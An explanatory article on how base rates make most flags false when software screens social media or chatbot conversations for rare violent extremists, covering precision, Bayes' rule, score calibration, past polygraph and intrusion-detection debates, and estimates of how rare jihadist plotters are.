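# Base rates and false positives when screening social media for violent extremists and other rare threats

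## What is being screened for, and how is accuracy measured?

Screening social media for violent threats means using software to search large numbers of posts, accounts and conversations for the few that point towards terrorism, mass shootings or other serious violence. The practice spread in the mid-2010s, when supporters of the Islamic State used Twitter to recruit and to celebrate attacks. In February 2016 Twitter announced that it had suspended more than 125,000 accounts for endorsing terrorism. It also warned that there was no "magic algorithm" for finding such material, as De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen recount in *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018). Governments and the companies that run AI chatbots now screen for threats too.

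### Posts, accounts and people

People use "detecting extremists" for three separate tasks: finding a piece of extremist content, finding an account that supports an extremist group, and finding a person who will commit violence. Each needs its own evidence because success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Content screening judges the words or images themselves. If moderators have already identified a video as terrorist propaganda, software can catch further copies by hashing, which reduces a file to a short string that works like a fingerprint. *Countering terrorism online with AI*, a report from the United Nations' counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT) and crime research institute (UNICRI), describes hashing as a complement to AI, since only AI can pick out material that nobody has seen before. Errors arise with new material because a threat, a joke and a news report can share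 most of their vocabulary.

Whether an account supports a group is judged from its overall pattern. De Smedt and his co-authors, a team of two language technologists and a specialist on the Islamic State, found 367 such accounts on Twitter by hand. They searched for words that jihadists favour, then looked at usernames, profile pictures, place names and the accounts' friends. They collected the accounts' tweets automatically and used them as examples of hate speech. Because they labelled accounts rather than individual tweets, a sample of these examples includes open calls for killing and also a user telling a friend "no problem".

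The evidence is thinnest for predicting who will carry out an attack. Pelzer (2020), in *Early Warning?*, describes a tool that computes 30 variables from a person's writing and compares them with a profile of lone attackers, which is based on eleven offenders. Pelzer's own project went through the case files of 72 German jihadists with terrorism-related convictions, and only a few of the files held anything the offender had written online. The author of an alarming post may not mean it, and Pelzer argues that finding out requires investigating the person offline. The UN report likewise expected the prediction of individual behaviour to remain "of very limited value". One reason it gave was the technology of the day, which has since improved enormously. The other was the unpredictability of human beings, which better language software does less to overcome.

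A study can easily set out to do one task and end up testing another. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), of the British defence company QinetiQ, set out to detect whether someone is likely to become involved in terrorism. They tested their system on 839 quotations from Wikiquote, a public collection of sayings by notable people, which three raters had sorted into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist". The test therefore measured how well the software reproduces the raters' opinion of a sentence, not whether it can forecast what an unknown person will do.

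Researchers define "extremist" differently. Lane and colleagues apply it to anyone who vocally opposes fundamental values, including democracy. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of the coded language of extremist groups, reserves it for ideologies that promote violence against an out-group. A peaceful campaigner for absolute monarchy is an extremist only by the first definition. So any claim about a detector has to first specify its target class, meaning exactly which posts, accounts or people it is supposed to find.

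### Who screens, and what a flag can lead to

On the large platforms, most flags lead only to a decision about the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The company is now moving towards what it calls AI-first enforcement. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account and when the law requires the company to inform the police.

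Governments attach heavier consequences to screening and often look for much more than violence. The US State Department requires applicants for many types of visa to make their social media accounts public for "online presence vetting". In August, Lewis (2026) reported in *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* on a leaked memo that would extend the rule to foreign reporters. The US immigration service screens immigrants' posts for antisemitic content and "anti-Americanism". In October 2025 the State Department said it had revoked six foreigners' visas over comments about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Officials say only that officers use "a variety of methods", so it is unclear how much of the screening is automated. In Germany, by contrast, when Pelzer wrote, police could patrol the internet without a specific suspicion but could not systematically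 analyse what users posted.

The AI companies read conversations that their users may think of as private. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems, including classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then read it in context and dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, method or time. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account of someone whose chats keep ending that way.

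*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts how software at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, flagged the chats of a Florida woman who had allegedly described a plan to shoot up a sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, the company judged the threat credible, and police arrested her. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary. Prosecutors need to show that she made a written threat, the offence she is charged with. A conviction would not show whether she would ever have attacked anyone.

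### From a score to a flag

The software at the start of these processes is usually a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. Its developers first turn each text into numbers. De Smedt and colleagues counted every run of three characters, so "kuffar" (unbelievers) and its variant spelling "kufr" share the run "kuf". Lane and colleagues used an existing language model that converts a sentence into 512 numbers. The program is then trained on examples labelled by people until it gives high scores to the target class and low scores to everything else.

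To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Meta's engineers write that technology that is too aggressive removes millions of harmless posts, while technology that is not aggressive enough misses a screenshot of a banned image because the computer's menu bar shows at the top. The choice is a matter of policy as much as engineering, and it can change quickly. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence" before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). With a higher threshold, the same models wrongly flag fewer posts but miss more real violations.

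### The measures

Suppose that a developer tests a detector on 2,000 accounts, half of them real targets and half ordinary users, with these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) |
| 1,000 ordinary users | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags. If it flags 950 out of 1,000, recall is 95%. Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of targets, which nobody knows outside a test. This is why some impressive figures from platforms are not recall. Meta reports in *How technology detects violations* that, for most categories, its technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user complains. The denominator is the content that Meta acted on, so it excludes violating posts that neither the software nor any user noticed.

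The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Recall divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio. In this example it is 19, so a target is 19 times as likely as a non-target to be flagged.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets. The system flagged 1,000 accounts, 950 of them correctly, so its precision is also 95%. Precision matters most to a person under suspicion because it is the chance that a flag is right. It equals recall here only because the system made 50 mistaken flags and also missed 50 targets. If the system had flagged 100 ordinary users instead of 50, recall would have stayed at 95% and precision would have dropped to about 90%.

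Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, here 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%. Headlines report this figure, but it can make a useless system look good when one class is much larger than the other. Lane and colleagues report 97% accuracy in detecting terrorism. Raters had labelled 28 of their 839 quotations as terrorist, so a program that never used that label would have been right about the other 811, which is also 97%. The accuracy figure alone does not show how many of the 28 the system found.

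F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It falls sharply when either of the two is low, and in the example it is again 95%. De Smedt and colleagues reported an F1 of 82%, from a recall of 82.26% and a precision of 82.30%. Even a system that flagged all 2,000 accounts in the table, without distinguishing between them, would have an F1 of 67%, from a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

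All of these numbers are for a single threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches 800 of the targets and flags 10 ordinary users, while a looser one catches 990 and flags 200. Recall rises from 80% to 99%, and the false positive rate from 1% to 20%. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. Joining the three settings with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.98. This is close to the maximum, but about four-fifths of the area comes from thresholds at which the system flags more than one ordinary user in five, which is too many for screening a platform.

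### Why researchers build balanced test sets

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the screened population that belongs to the target class. In the table it is 50%, which makes the table a balanced test set. Researchers know that no social network is balanced like this, but they build such sets mostly for practical reasons.

Targets are rare. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of the text that developers use to train language models, found about one extremist document in every 2,000 drawn at random, though its method could only give a lower bound. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 1,000 extremist documents would have to go through two million, which would take one reader more than 5,500 hours at ten seconds each. De Smedt and colleagues avoided this by searching where they expected to find jihadists. They then gathered tweets on similar subjects from journalists, imams and other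 Muslims, and added 15,000 random tweets to make the harmless set as large as the hateful one.

Labels are expensive too, because a careful project needs several judges for each item, and the judges disagree about what extremism is. A researcher who can afford only a few thousand labels learns more about recall from a set with many targets. In a set with only 28, one extra hit or miss changes recall by almost four percentage points.

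Rare examples also make training harder. A classifier that sees almost nothing but harmless text can do well in training by calling everything harmless. Developers counter this by showing it the rare examples repeatedly, as Lane and colleagues did, or by making mistakes on them count for more. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) used the second method on a sample of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, about 12% of them hateful. Neither method requires a balanced test, because developers can use it in training without changing the test data. In practice, though, the training and test data often come from the same pool. De Smedt and colleagues trained on two-thirds of their 90,000 tweets and tested on the remaining third, rotating the parts, so the test data were as evenly split as the training data.

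They wrote that their 82% came from "lab conditions" and that in real life there would probably be thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one. The same doubt applies to the 95% in the table. If the detector kept its 95% recall and 5% false positive rate on a network where one user in ten thousand is a target, how likely would a flag be to be right?

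## Why are most flagged users innocent when the target is rare?

About one flag in 527 would be correct. Suppose the network has one million users, 100 of whom are targets. The detector catches 95 of the targets, but it also mistakenly flags 5% of the other 999,900 users, which is 49,995 people. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged accounts therefore belong to targets. The rest belong to people who are innocent in the limited sense that they are not in the target class. On the balanced test, 95% of the detector's flags were correct. It still flags innocent people at the same rate, but there are now 9,999 of them for every target.

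### The formula

The same calculation works for any detector. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate, b for the base rate and N for the number of users. The network has bN targets, and the system flags rbN of them. It has (1 − b)N non-targets, and the system flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

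So the size of the network doesn't affect precision, because a network a hundred times larger yields a hundred times as many real finds and a hundred times as many false accusations. The base rate matters a great deal. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of software that detects fraudulent websites, shows from the same formula that precision always falls as the base rate falls if r and f stay the same. For rare targets the fall is nearly proportional, so cutting the base rate to a tenth cuts precision to about a tenth of its former value.

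The formula becomes easier to use in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a target has odds of 1 to 9,999. Dividing the correct flags by the mistaken ones gives

precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability given new evidence. The 95% detector has a likelihood ratio of 19, so a flag raises the odds that a user is a target from 1:9,999 to 19:9,999, or roughly 1:526. A flag that multiplies the odds by 19 is good evidence by most standards, but the user is still almost certainly innocent because the odds were so low to begin with.

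### From the test set to a million users

On a balanced test set, the odds before a flag are 1 to 1, so the odds after it equal the likelihood ratio. The precision p alone therefore gives the likelihood ratio, as p / (1 − p). A precision of 90% gives a likelihood ratio of 9, 95% gives 19 and 99% gives 99. The 82.30% precision that De Smedt and colleagues reported gives about 4.6. With a thousand safe tweets for every hateful one, about one in 216 of their system's flags would be right.

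If the share of targets in the test set is some other number t, the odds in the test have to come out first:

r / f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − t) / t

A detector with 60% precision on a test set in which 12% of the items are targets has a likelihood ratio of (60/40) × (88/12) = 11. A detector with 90% precision on a balanced set has a likelihood ratio of 9, so its flags are weaker evidence despite its higher precision.

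Here is the 95% detector on one million users at four base rates:

| Base rate | Targets | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 49,995 | 0.19% |

The detector is 95% accurate and makes 50,000 mistakes in every row, but more of those mistakes are false accusations when targets are rarer. In the balanced population, half are missed targets and half are false accusations. When 1 person in 10,000 is a target, 5 are missed targets and 49,995 are false accusations.

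The total number of flags barely changes either. It is 50,900 when the network has 1,000 targets and 50,090 when it has 100, and it would be 50,000 if there were none. An agency that counts its flags therefore learns almost nothing about how many dangerous people are on the network.

Accuracy is misleading here, because a program that never flags anyone scores higher than the detector. It misclassifies only the 100 targets, so its accuracy is 99.99%. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, a study of rare events such as cardiac arrest in hospital, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) state the general rule that doing nothing has an accuracy of 1 − b. F1 does reflect the problem, falling from 95% to about 0.4% between the top and bottom rows, but the area under the ROC curve does not, because it depends only on r and f at each threshold.

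### How low the false positive rate has to be

Half the flags are right when the system flags as many targets as innocents, or when rb equals f(1 − b). With a recall of 95% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this requires a false positive rate of 0.95/9,999, or about 1 in 10,500. The detector in the table wrongly flags 1 innocent user in 20, more than 500 times that rate. Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate could be only slightly higher, at 1 in 9,999. As a rule of thumb, if the false positive rate is higher than the base rate, most flags are wrong, however good the recall.

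Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies this to the risk scores that US courts use to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. To reach a precision p at a base rate b, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/b. For half its flags to be right, it needs a ratio of 99 at a base rate of 1 in 100, and 9,999 at 1 in 10,000. For nine flags in ten to be right at the lower base rate, it needs about 90,000. Pollanen puts the ratios of existing court tools between 2 and 6. Those tools use criminal records rather than posts, so the figure cannot be carried over to social media, but it gives an idea of how well people have forecast violence with a good deal of information about each person.

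When targets are rare, precision depends far more on false positives than on recall. If the detector in the table found all 100 targets instead of 95, its precision would rise only from 0.19% to 0.20%. If it flagged half as many innocent users, its precision would double. A balanced test can therefore rank the less precise of two detectors higher. A cautious detector that finds only 60% of targets but flags one innocent user in 1,000 would be about 80% accurate on a balanced test, compared with 95% for the detector in the table. But on the network with 100 targets, it would flag 60 of them and about 1,000 innocent users, for a precision of 5.7%, about 30 times that of the detector in the table.

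*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found such a reversal among detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, one detector on its own has a precision of 57%, while a combination of several detectors has a precision of only 13% because its false positive rate is more than nine times higher.

The usual way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold, which lowers recall. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (Goga, Loiseau and colleagues, 2015) measured this loss on a different task, matching Twitter users to their Facebook profiles. On a small random sample, the standard methods achieved over 90% recall at 95% precision. On a test that preserved the difficulty of searching all of Facebook, where many strangers share a name and a town, recall at 95% precision fell to 19%. Human workers achieved 40% under similar conditions.

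### Why a score of 95% does not mean 95% likely

Along with a flag, many systems give reviewers a score that looks like a probability. If the model was trained on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, a user who scores 0.95 has a 95% chance of being a target only if half the users being screened are targets. This is because the score depends on both the user's text and how common targets were in the training data.

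Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction. In odds form, with t now the share of targets in the training data, it is

corrected odds = score odds × b / (1 − b) ÷ t / (1 − t)

A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by the training odds of 1 to 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by the actual odds of 1 to 9,999 gives 19 to 9,999, a probability of 0.19%. An account would need an uncorrected score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being a target. The 0.19% matches the precision in the table only because 19 appears in both calculations. Precision is an average over all accounts above the threshold, and an individual account can differ from it. An account with a score of 0.999, for example, would have a corrected probability of about 9%.

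Evidence from medicine suggests that models often overestimate the probability of a rare class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular technique for balancing training data, concludes that models trained on data balanced this way make that error. In the studies it discusses, balancing generally did not help models rank cases better, and adjusting the threshold raised recall just as much without distorting the probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after repeating a range of published clinical prediction tasks.

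The correction is exact only if balancing changed nothing except the proportions of the two classes. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested this on five public datasets. In the most imbalanced, with 70 non-targets per target, discarding non-targets until the classes were equal widened the typical gap between predicted and observed probability from under 1 percentage point to about 40. Most of that error came from training on only the 50 or so examples that remained, which the formula cannot correct. The formula also fails for SMOTE, which creates artificial targets by interpolating between real ones and so changes what a target looks like. Liu recommends recalibrating the scores on labelled data that the model has not seen. That is practical when one case in 70 is a target, but at 1 in 10,000, someone would have to label about a million randomly sampled users to find 100 targets.

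Correcting a score also requires knowing the base rate. Saerens and his co-authors estimate it from the scores. Their method starts with the training proportion, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a model trained on equal classes. When the true base rate was 20%, the method gave 21.4%, and when it was 10%, it gave 14.7%. They did not test lower base rates, but because the estimate was already nearly 50% too high at 10%, the method may be unreliable for targets a thousand times rarer.

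Correcting a score makes it more accurate as a probability but doesn't make the detector any better. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged, so the system flags the same users and gives them lower numbers. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, warns that a doctor who sees a single-digit percentage may dismiss a recording that deserves a second look. It recommends reporting a level of suspicion relative to other cases instead of a probability. For accusations of violence, the opposite worry seems at least as serious, since a reviewer who sees "very high suspicion" may forget that nearly everyone at that level is innocent.

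### What the calculation assumes

All of this assumes that recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) are the same in use as they were in the test. If the targets and non-targets are of the same kind as before, rarity alone does not change either rate, because r is measured only on targets and f only on non-targets. According to Saerens and colleagues, this requires that the examples were chosen by class and not by their features. A researcher who finds extremists by searching for their favourite words violates this condition, and r and f may then be quite different on real users.

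Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked the formula against known answers in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector scanned share-price data for sudden jumps to find the moments of official economic announcements, and they compared its results with the official calendar. Precision was 100% on a set of dates that were all real announcements, 91% on a set where 82% were real, and 18.3% on a set where only about 10% were real. The formula gives 17.7% for the last set, whereas averaging the first two results would give 95.5%.

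It was not a pure test of the assumption, because the researchers used each set's own recall in the formula, and recall varied from 90% on the first set to about two-thirds on the others. The false positive rate was much steadier, at about one in three. A test can reveal little when nearly everything in it is a target. The detector wrongly accepts a third of all ordinary dates, but it looked flawless on the first set because that set contained no ordinary dates.

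The false positive rate is also an average, so it can be much higher for some groups of innocent people than for others. In an invented example from Pollanen, 3% of the people in each of two groups are violent, and a tool finds 62.4% of them. Police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members have more entries in their records. The tool wrongly flags 14.8% of the harmless people in that group and 1.1% in the other, so only 11% of its flags are right in the more-policed group, compared with 64% in the other. In real data on the COMPAS tool from a Florida county, Pollanen found false positive rates for violent reoffending of 4.9% among white defendants and 14.2% among Black defendants. On social media, the people most often wrongly flagged would be those who write about violence for other reasons, such as reporters and researchers.

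### An old argument

Psychologists made this argument long before social media existed. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test used to diagnose patients or predict how they will fare is worth having only if it leads to more correct decisions than one could make from the base rates alone. The 95% detector fails that standard, since flagging nobody is right more often. Meehl and Rosen complained that nobody could tell whether most published tests met it, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

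Their warning about missing base rates has held up better than their criterion, which treats a missed suicide and a false alarm as equally bad. Few people would accept that for suicide or for terrorism.

By the 1970s critics were applying the argument to security and criminal law. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, cites the psychologist David Lykken's objection to companies that gave lie detector tests to their entire staff when only a few had done anything wrong. She also cites Alan Dershowitz and others on preventive detention, who argued that violence is so rare that a person the authorities lock up as potentially dangerous is more likely than not to be harmless.

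By 1999 the argument had reached computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day. With two break-ins a day and ten records showing traces of each, only 20 of the million records would be suspicious. Even with perfect recall, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson estimated, the network's only security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He doubted that the officer would still pay attention, because research on operators in places such as power stations suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm even when half its warnings are real.

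The best-known example for security screening comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, whose weapons laboratories were giving polygraph tests to their employees. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It generously assumed a polygraph with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which is better than the research gave it reason to expect. It then compared two thresholds:

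| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies | Employees judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

With the stricter setting, the test is right about more than 99.5% of employees, but it misses eight of the ten spies, and 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. Passing everyone would be right about 99.9% of employees. The base rate here, 1 in 1,000, is ten times the rate in the last row of the earlier table. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees, and that if agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, never directly to action against the employee.

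### Why people keep missing it

Psychologists have studied why this result still surprises people despite its long history. In a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

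Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Green. The other 85 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Green. So 12 of the 29 "Green" reports, or 41%, would be right. Bar-Hillel reports that across three studies with 147 participants, the median and most common answers were both 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy.

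Bar-Hillel ruled out several explanations for why people ignored the mix of cabs, including confusing wording and the order of the information. They ignored it because they thought it had nothing to do with the case. In an experiment she cites, participants could choose between arguments that the base rate mattered, that the witness mattered, or that both did, and half still chose the witness alone. In the journal version of her work, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), she concludes that people do combine the two kinds of information when both seem equally relevant to the case. A moderator or police officer looking at a flagged account is in much the same position as these participants, because the million quiet accounts seem to have nothing to do with the user whose angry posts are on the screen.

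She also refutes the plausible argument that, because a witness is right 80% of the time, any given report from that witness is 80% likely to be right. The same reasoning would make a flag 95% likely to be right if the detector is right about 95% of users. The 95% is an average over all the detector's verdicts, and its mistakes are concentrated in the flags. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 5% of its verdicts on a million users are flags, but these include 49,995 of its 50,000 mistakes.

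A related mistake is to confuse the chance that a target gets flagged with the chance that a flagged person is a target. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues doing this. Professional training does not reliably prevent it. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates to varying degrees when answering questions about imaginary patients. One case was a possible wrist fracture with a prior probability of 5%. If a scan with 85% recall and a 25% false positive rate comes back positive, the probability rises to only about 15%.

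Counts make such problems easier because they already include the base rate. "95% recall, 5% false positives, 1 in 10,000" gives three rates for three different groups, and the reader has to multiply them in the right order. With "95 targets and 49,995 innocent people", the reader only has to divide 95 by the total. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* gave its participants each rate both as a fraction and as a count, such as 5 in 1,000, because earlier studies had found that some people, including clinicians, are more comfortable with counts.

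*An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, describes a city of a million people with 100 terrorists and a surveillance system that correctly classifies 99% of terrorists and 99% of everyone else. The system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people. That is a fifth as many false alarms as the 95% detector raises, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are still false.

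Pollanen wants courts to state on the risk report how often its label is right, so that a judge who reads "high violence risk" also reads that the label is right about one time in nine. Calculating the same figure for a social media flag would require a figure for the base rate.

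## How rare are violent extremists, and what sets them apart from other extremists?

The base rate depends on which extremists one counts, in which population and over what period. More than 13% of young white men in the United States endorse the core ideas of white nationalism, according to *Personal hardship and online isolation predict support for white nationalism* (Dolan, 2026). *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021) puts the number of new jihadist terrorists in Western countries at about 3 per 100 million people a year. People call both groups extremists, but the first is about four million times as common in its population as the second is in the West.

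### From opinions to attacks

Opinion surveys give the highest figures, and these vary widely from place to place. *Faces of radicalism* (Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues, 2020) collected several. In the 2008 European Values Survey, 5.3% of participants said terrorism is sometimes justifiable. In a 2007 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of Palestinian respondents called suicide bombings often justifiable. The questions differ, but the base rate for a detector of support for terrorism would clearly be very different in the two places.

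Far fewer people join extremist groups than hold extremist views. For *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) asked 706 adults in Britain, the United States and western Europe directly about extremism. They found that 4.3% reported extremist views and 10.9% had been in contact with extremists online, but only one person had joined an extremist group. With a single case, sampling error alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 28,000.

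For people who go beyond holding extremist views, the figures come from official counts rather than surveys. Hegghammer's *The Future of Jihadism in Europe* (2016) reports that more than 5,000 European Muslims went to fight in Syria between 2011 and 2016. Police in the European Union, excluding the United Kingdom, arrested almost 1,600 people in jihadism-related investigations between 2011 and 2015. The rough rates in the table assume a population of 500 million for the first count and 440 million for the second.

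| Target | Population | Cases per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses core white nationalist ideas (Dolan) | Young white men in the US | More than 13 million |
| Reports extremist views (Clemmow and colleagues) | Survey panel, mostly British and American | 4.3 million |
| Has joined an extremist group (Clemmow and colleagues) | The same panel | About 140,000 |
| Goes to fight in Syria (Hegghammer) | Europe | About 200 a year |
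| Faces arrest in a jihadism-related investigation (Hegghammer) | EU without the UK | About 70 a year |
| Takes part in a jihadist plot at home (Sageman) | Western countries | About 3 a year |

The survey rows count everyone who fits the description at the time, while the other rows count new cases each year, so the differences between the two kinds of row are only approximate. But those differences are so large that the choice of target matters far more than this imprecision.

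### Three in 100 million

Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer who has interviewed hundreds of people accused of jihadist terrorism, counted 63 plots in the West in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with about 210 people directly involved (*Recent Trends in Global neo-Jihadi Terrorism in the West*). In a Western population of roughly 700 million, that is 3 people per 100 million a year. According to The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017), his later book counted 66 plots and 220 people between 2002 and 2012, which gives nearly the same rate.

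An American count gives a similar result. In the 15 years after 2001, an average of 11 people a year carried out jihadist attacks in the United States or were arrested for plotting them, according to the research institute RAND. In a country of about 310 million people, that is 3.5 per 100 million a year.

Sageman included foiled plots if someone had taken a practical step, such as buying material for a bomb. By his reckoning only seven of the 63 plots succeeded, so counting only successful attacks would give a much lower rate. He left out people who had only talked about an attack. He also left out those whom undercover police had helped to plan one, because he doubted that they would have gone through with it alone. His count also omits people who only sent money and any plot that nobody discovered.

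The count's largest omission is attackers with other ideologies. It leaves out Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, and every other far-right attacker. It would also leave out people whom researchers call nihilistic violent extremists, who are fixated on violence itself more than on any political cause. In *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, Scrivens and Chermak (2025) wrote that very little was known about this group, especially about what its members do online. Anyone now screening for nihilistic attackers therefore has no figure comparable to Sageman's, even a rough one.

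The rate also changes over time. The number of plots in Sageman's data peaked at ten in 2004. Hegghammer found 29 well-documented plots in Europe in 2015 and 2016, about two and a half times the usual number for two years. Bergen told Congress in *Global Terrorism* (2019) that the threat from the Islamic State to the United States had receded with the loss of its territory. One event can greatly change a rate based on deaths. The Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* gives 3,046 murders by foreign-born terrorists in the United States from 1975 to 2023, or 62 a year. The average from 2002 on, which excludes the September 2001 attacks, is about two a year.

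The base rate also depends on how far ahead the screener looks. Sageman's figure is for one year. At that rate, about 30 people per 100 million would join a plot within the next ten years, and fewer than 1 per 100 million would do so within the next 100 days.

Suppose a system screens 100 million people for the 3 who will join a plot this year. It finds all three and has a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. This false positive rate is 50 times lower than that of the 95% detector in the previous section, but the system still flags about 100,000 innocent people, so only one flag in about 33,000 is right. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only 1 person in 33 million.

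Sageman made the same calculation with a specificity of 99% and got about 333,000 wrongful arrests for every terrorist. He also calculated that if the police examined only the 25 million or so Muslims in the West, they would still arrest about 12,000 innocent people for each terrorist. That approach would also treat a whole religion as suspect.

### Extreme views without violence

These calculations use one average false positive rate for everyone. The real rate is probably highest among the many people who share attackers' views but never hurt anyone, because they resemble attackers most closely.

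The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through sympathisers and those who justify violence, to the few who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. Someone can be near the top of the opinion pyramid and at the bottom of the action pyramid. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite McCauley and Moskalenko for the estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever commit a terrorist offence.

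Even an estimate that 1% of extremists are terrorists may be far too high. If 4.3% of people hold extremist views, as in Clemmow's survey, a population of 100 million includes 4.3 million extremists, and 1% of them is 43,000. At Sageman's rate, 100 million people produce 150 jihadist terrorists in 50 years. Adding other ideologies would raise that number, but it would have to rise almost 300-fold to reach 43,000.

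Sageman had drawn the same distinction. He complained that "radicalisation" means both acquiring extreme ideas and turning to violence, which leads people to assume that those who praise violence will commit it. He wrote that thousands of young people boasted online of being holy warriors, but very few did anything. In his 2021 article, he describes the false positives of terrorist detection as mainly open sympathisers who never turn to violence.

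Sympathisers are the hardest non-attackers to rule out. A perfect detector of extremist views would flag all 4.3 million people who hold them and nobody else. If the three future attackers are among them, it would rule out 96% of the population without missing an attacker, yet only 3 of the 4.3 million people flagged would join a plot. Better software for recognising extremist language could not improve on this, because attackers and sympathisers use the same language. Separating the two groups requires some other difference between them.

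### Warning signs in ordinary lives

Studying only attackers cannot reveal such a difference. If 60% of attackers had a grievance, that sets them apart only if fewer than 60% of other people have one. According to Pohjonen's *‘Terrorism Informatics’ Part IV*, one of the standard errors in research on online extremism is to study only cases in which radicalisation led to violence.

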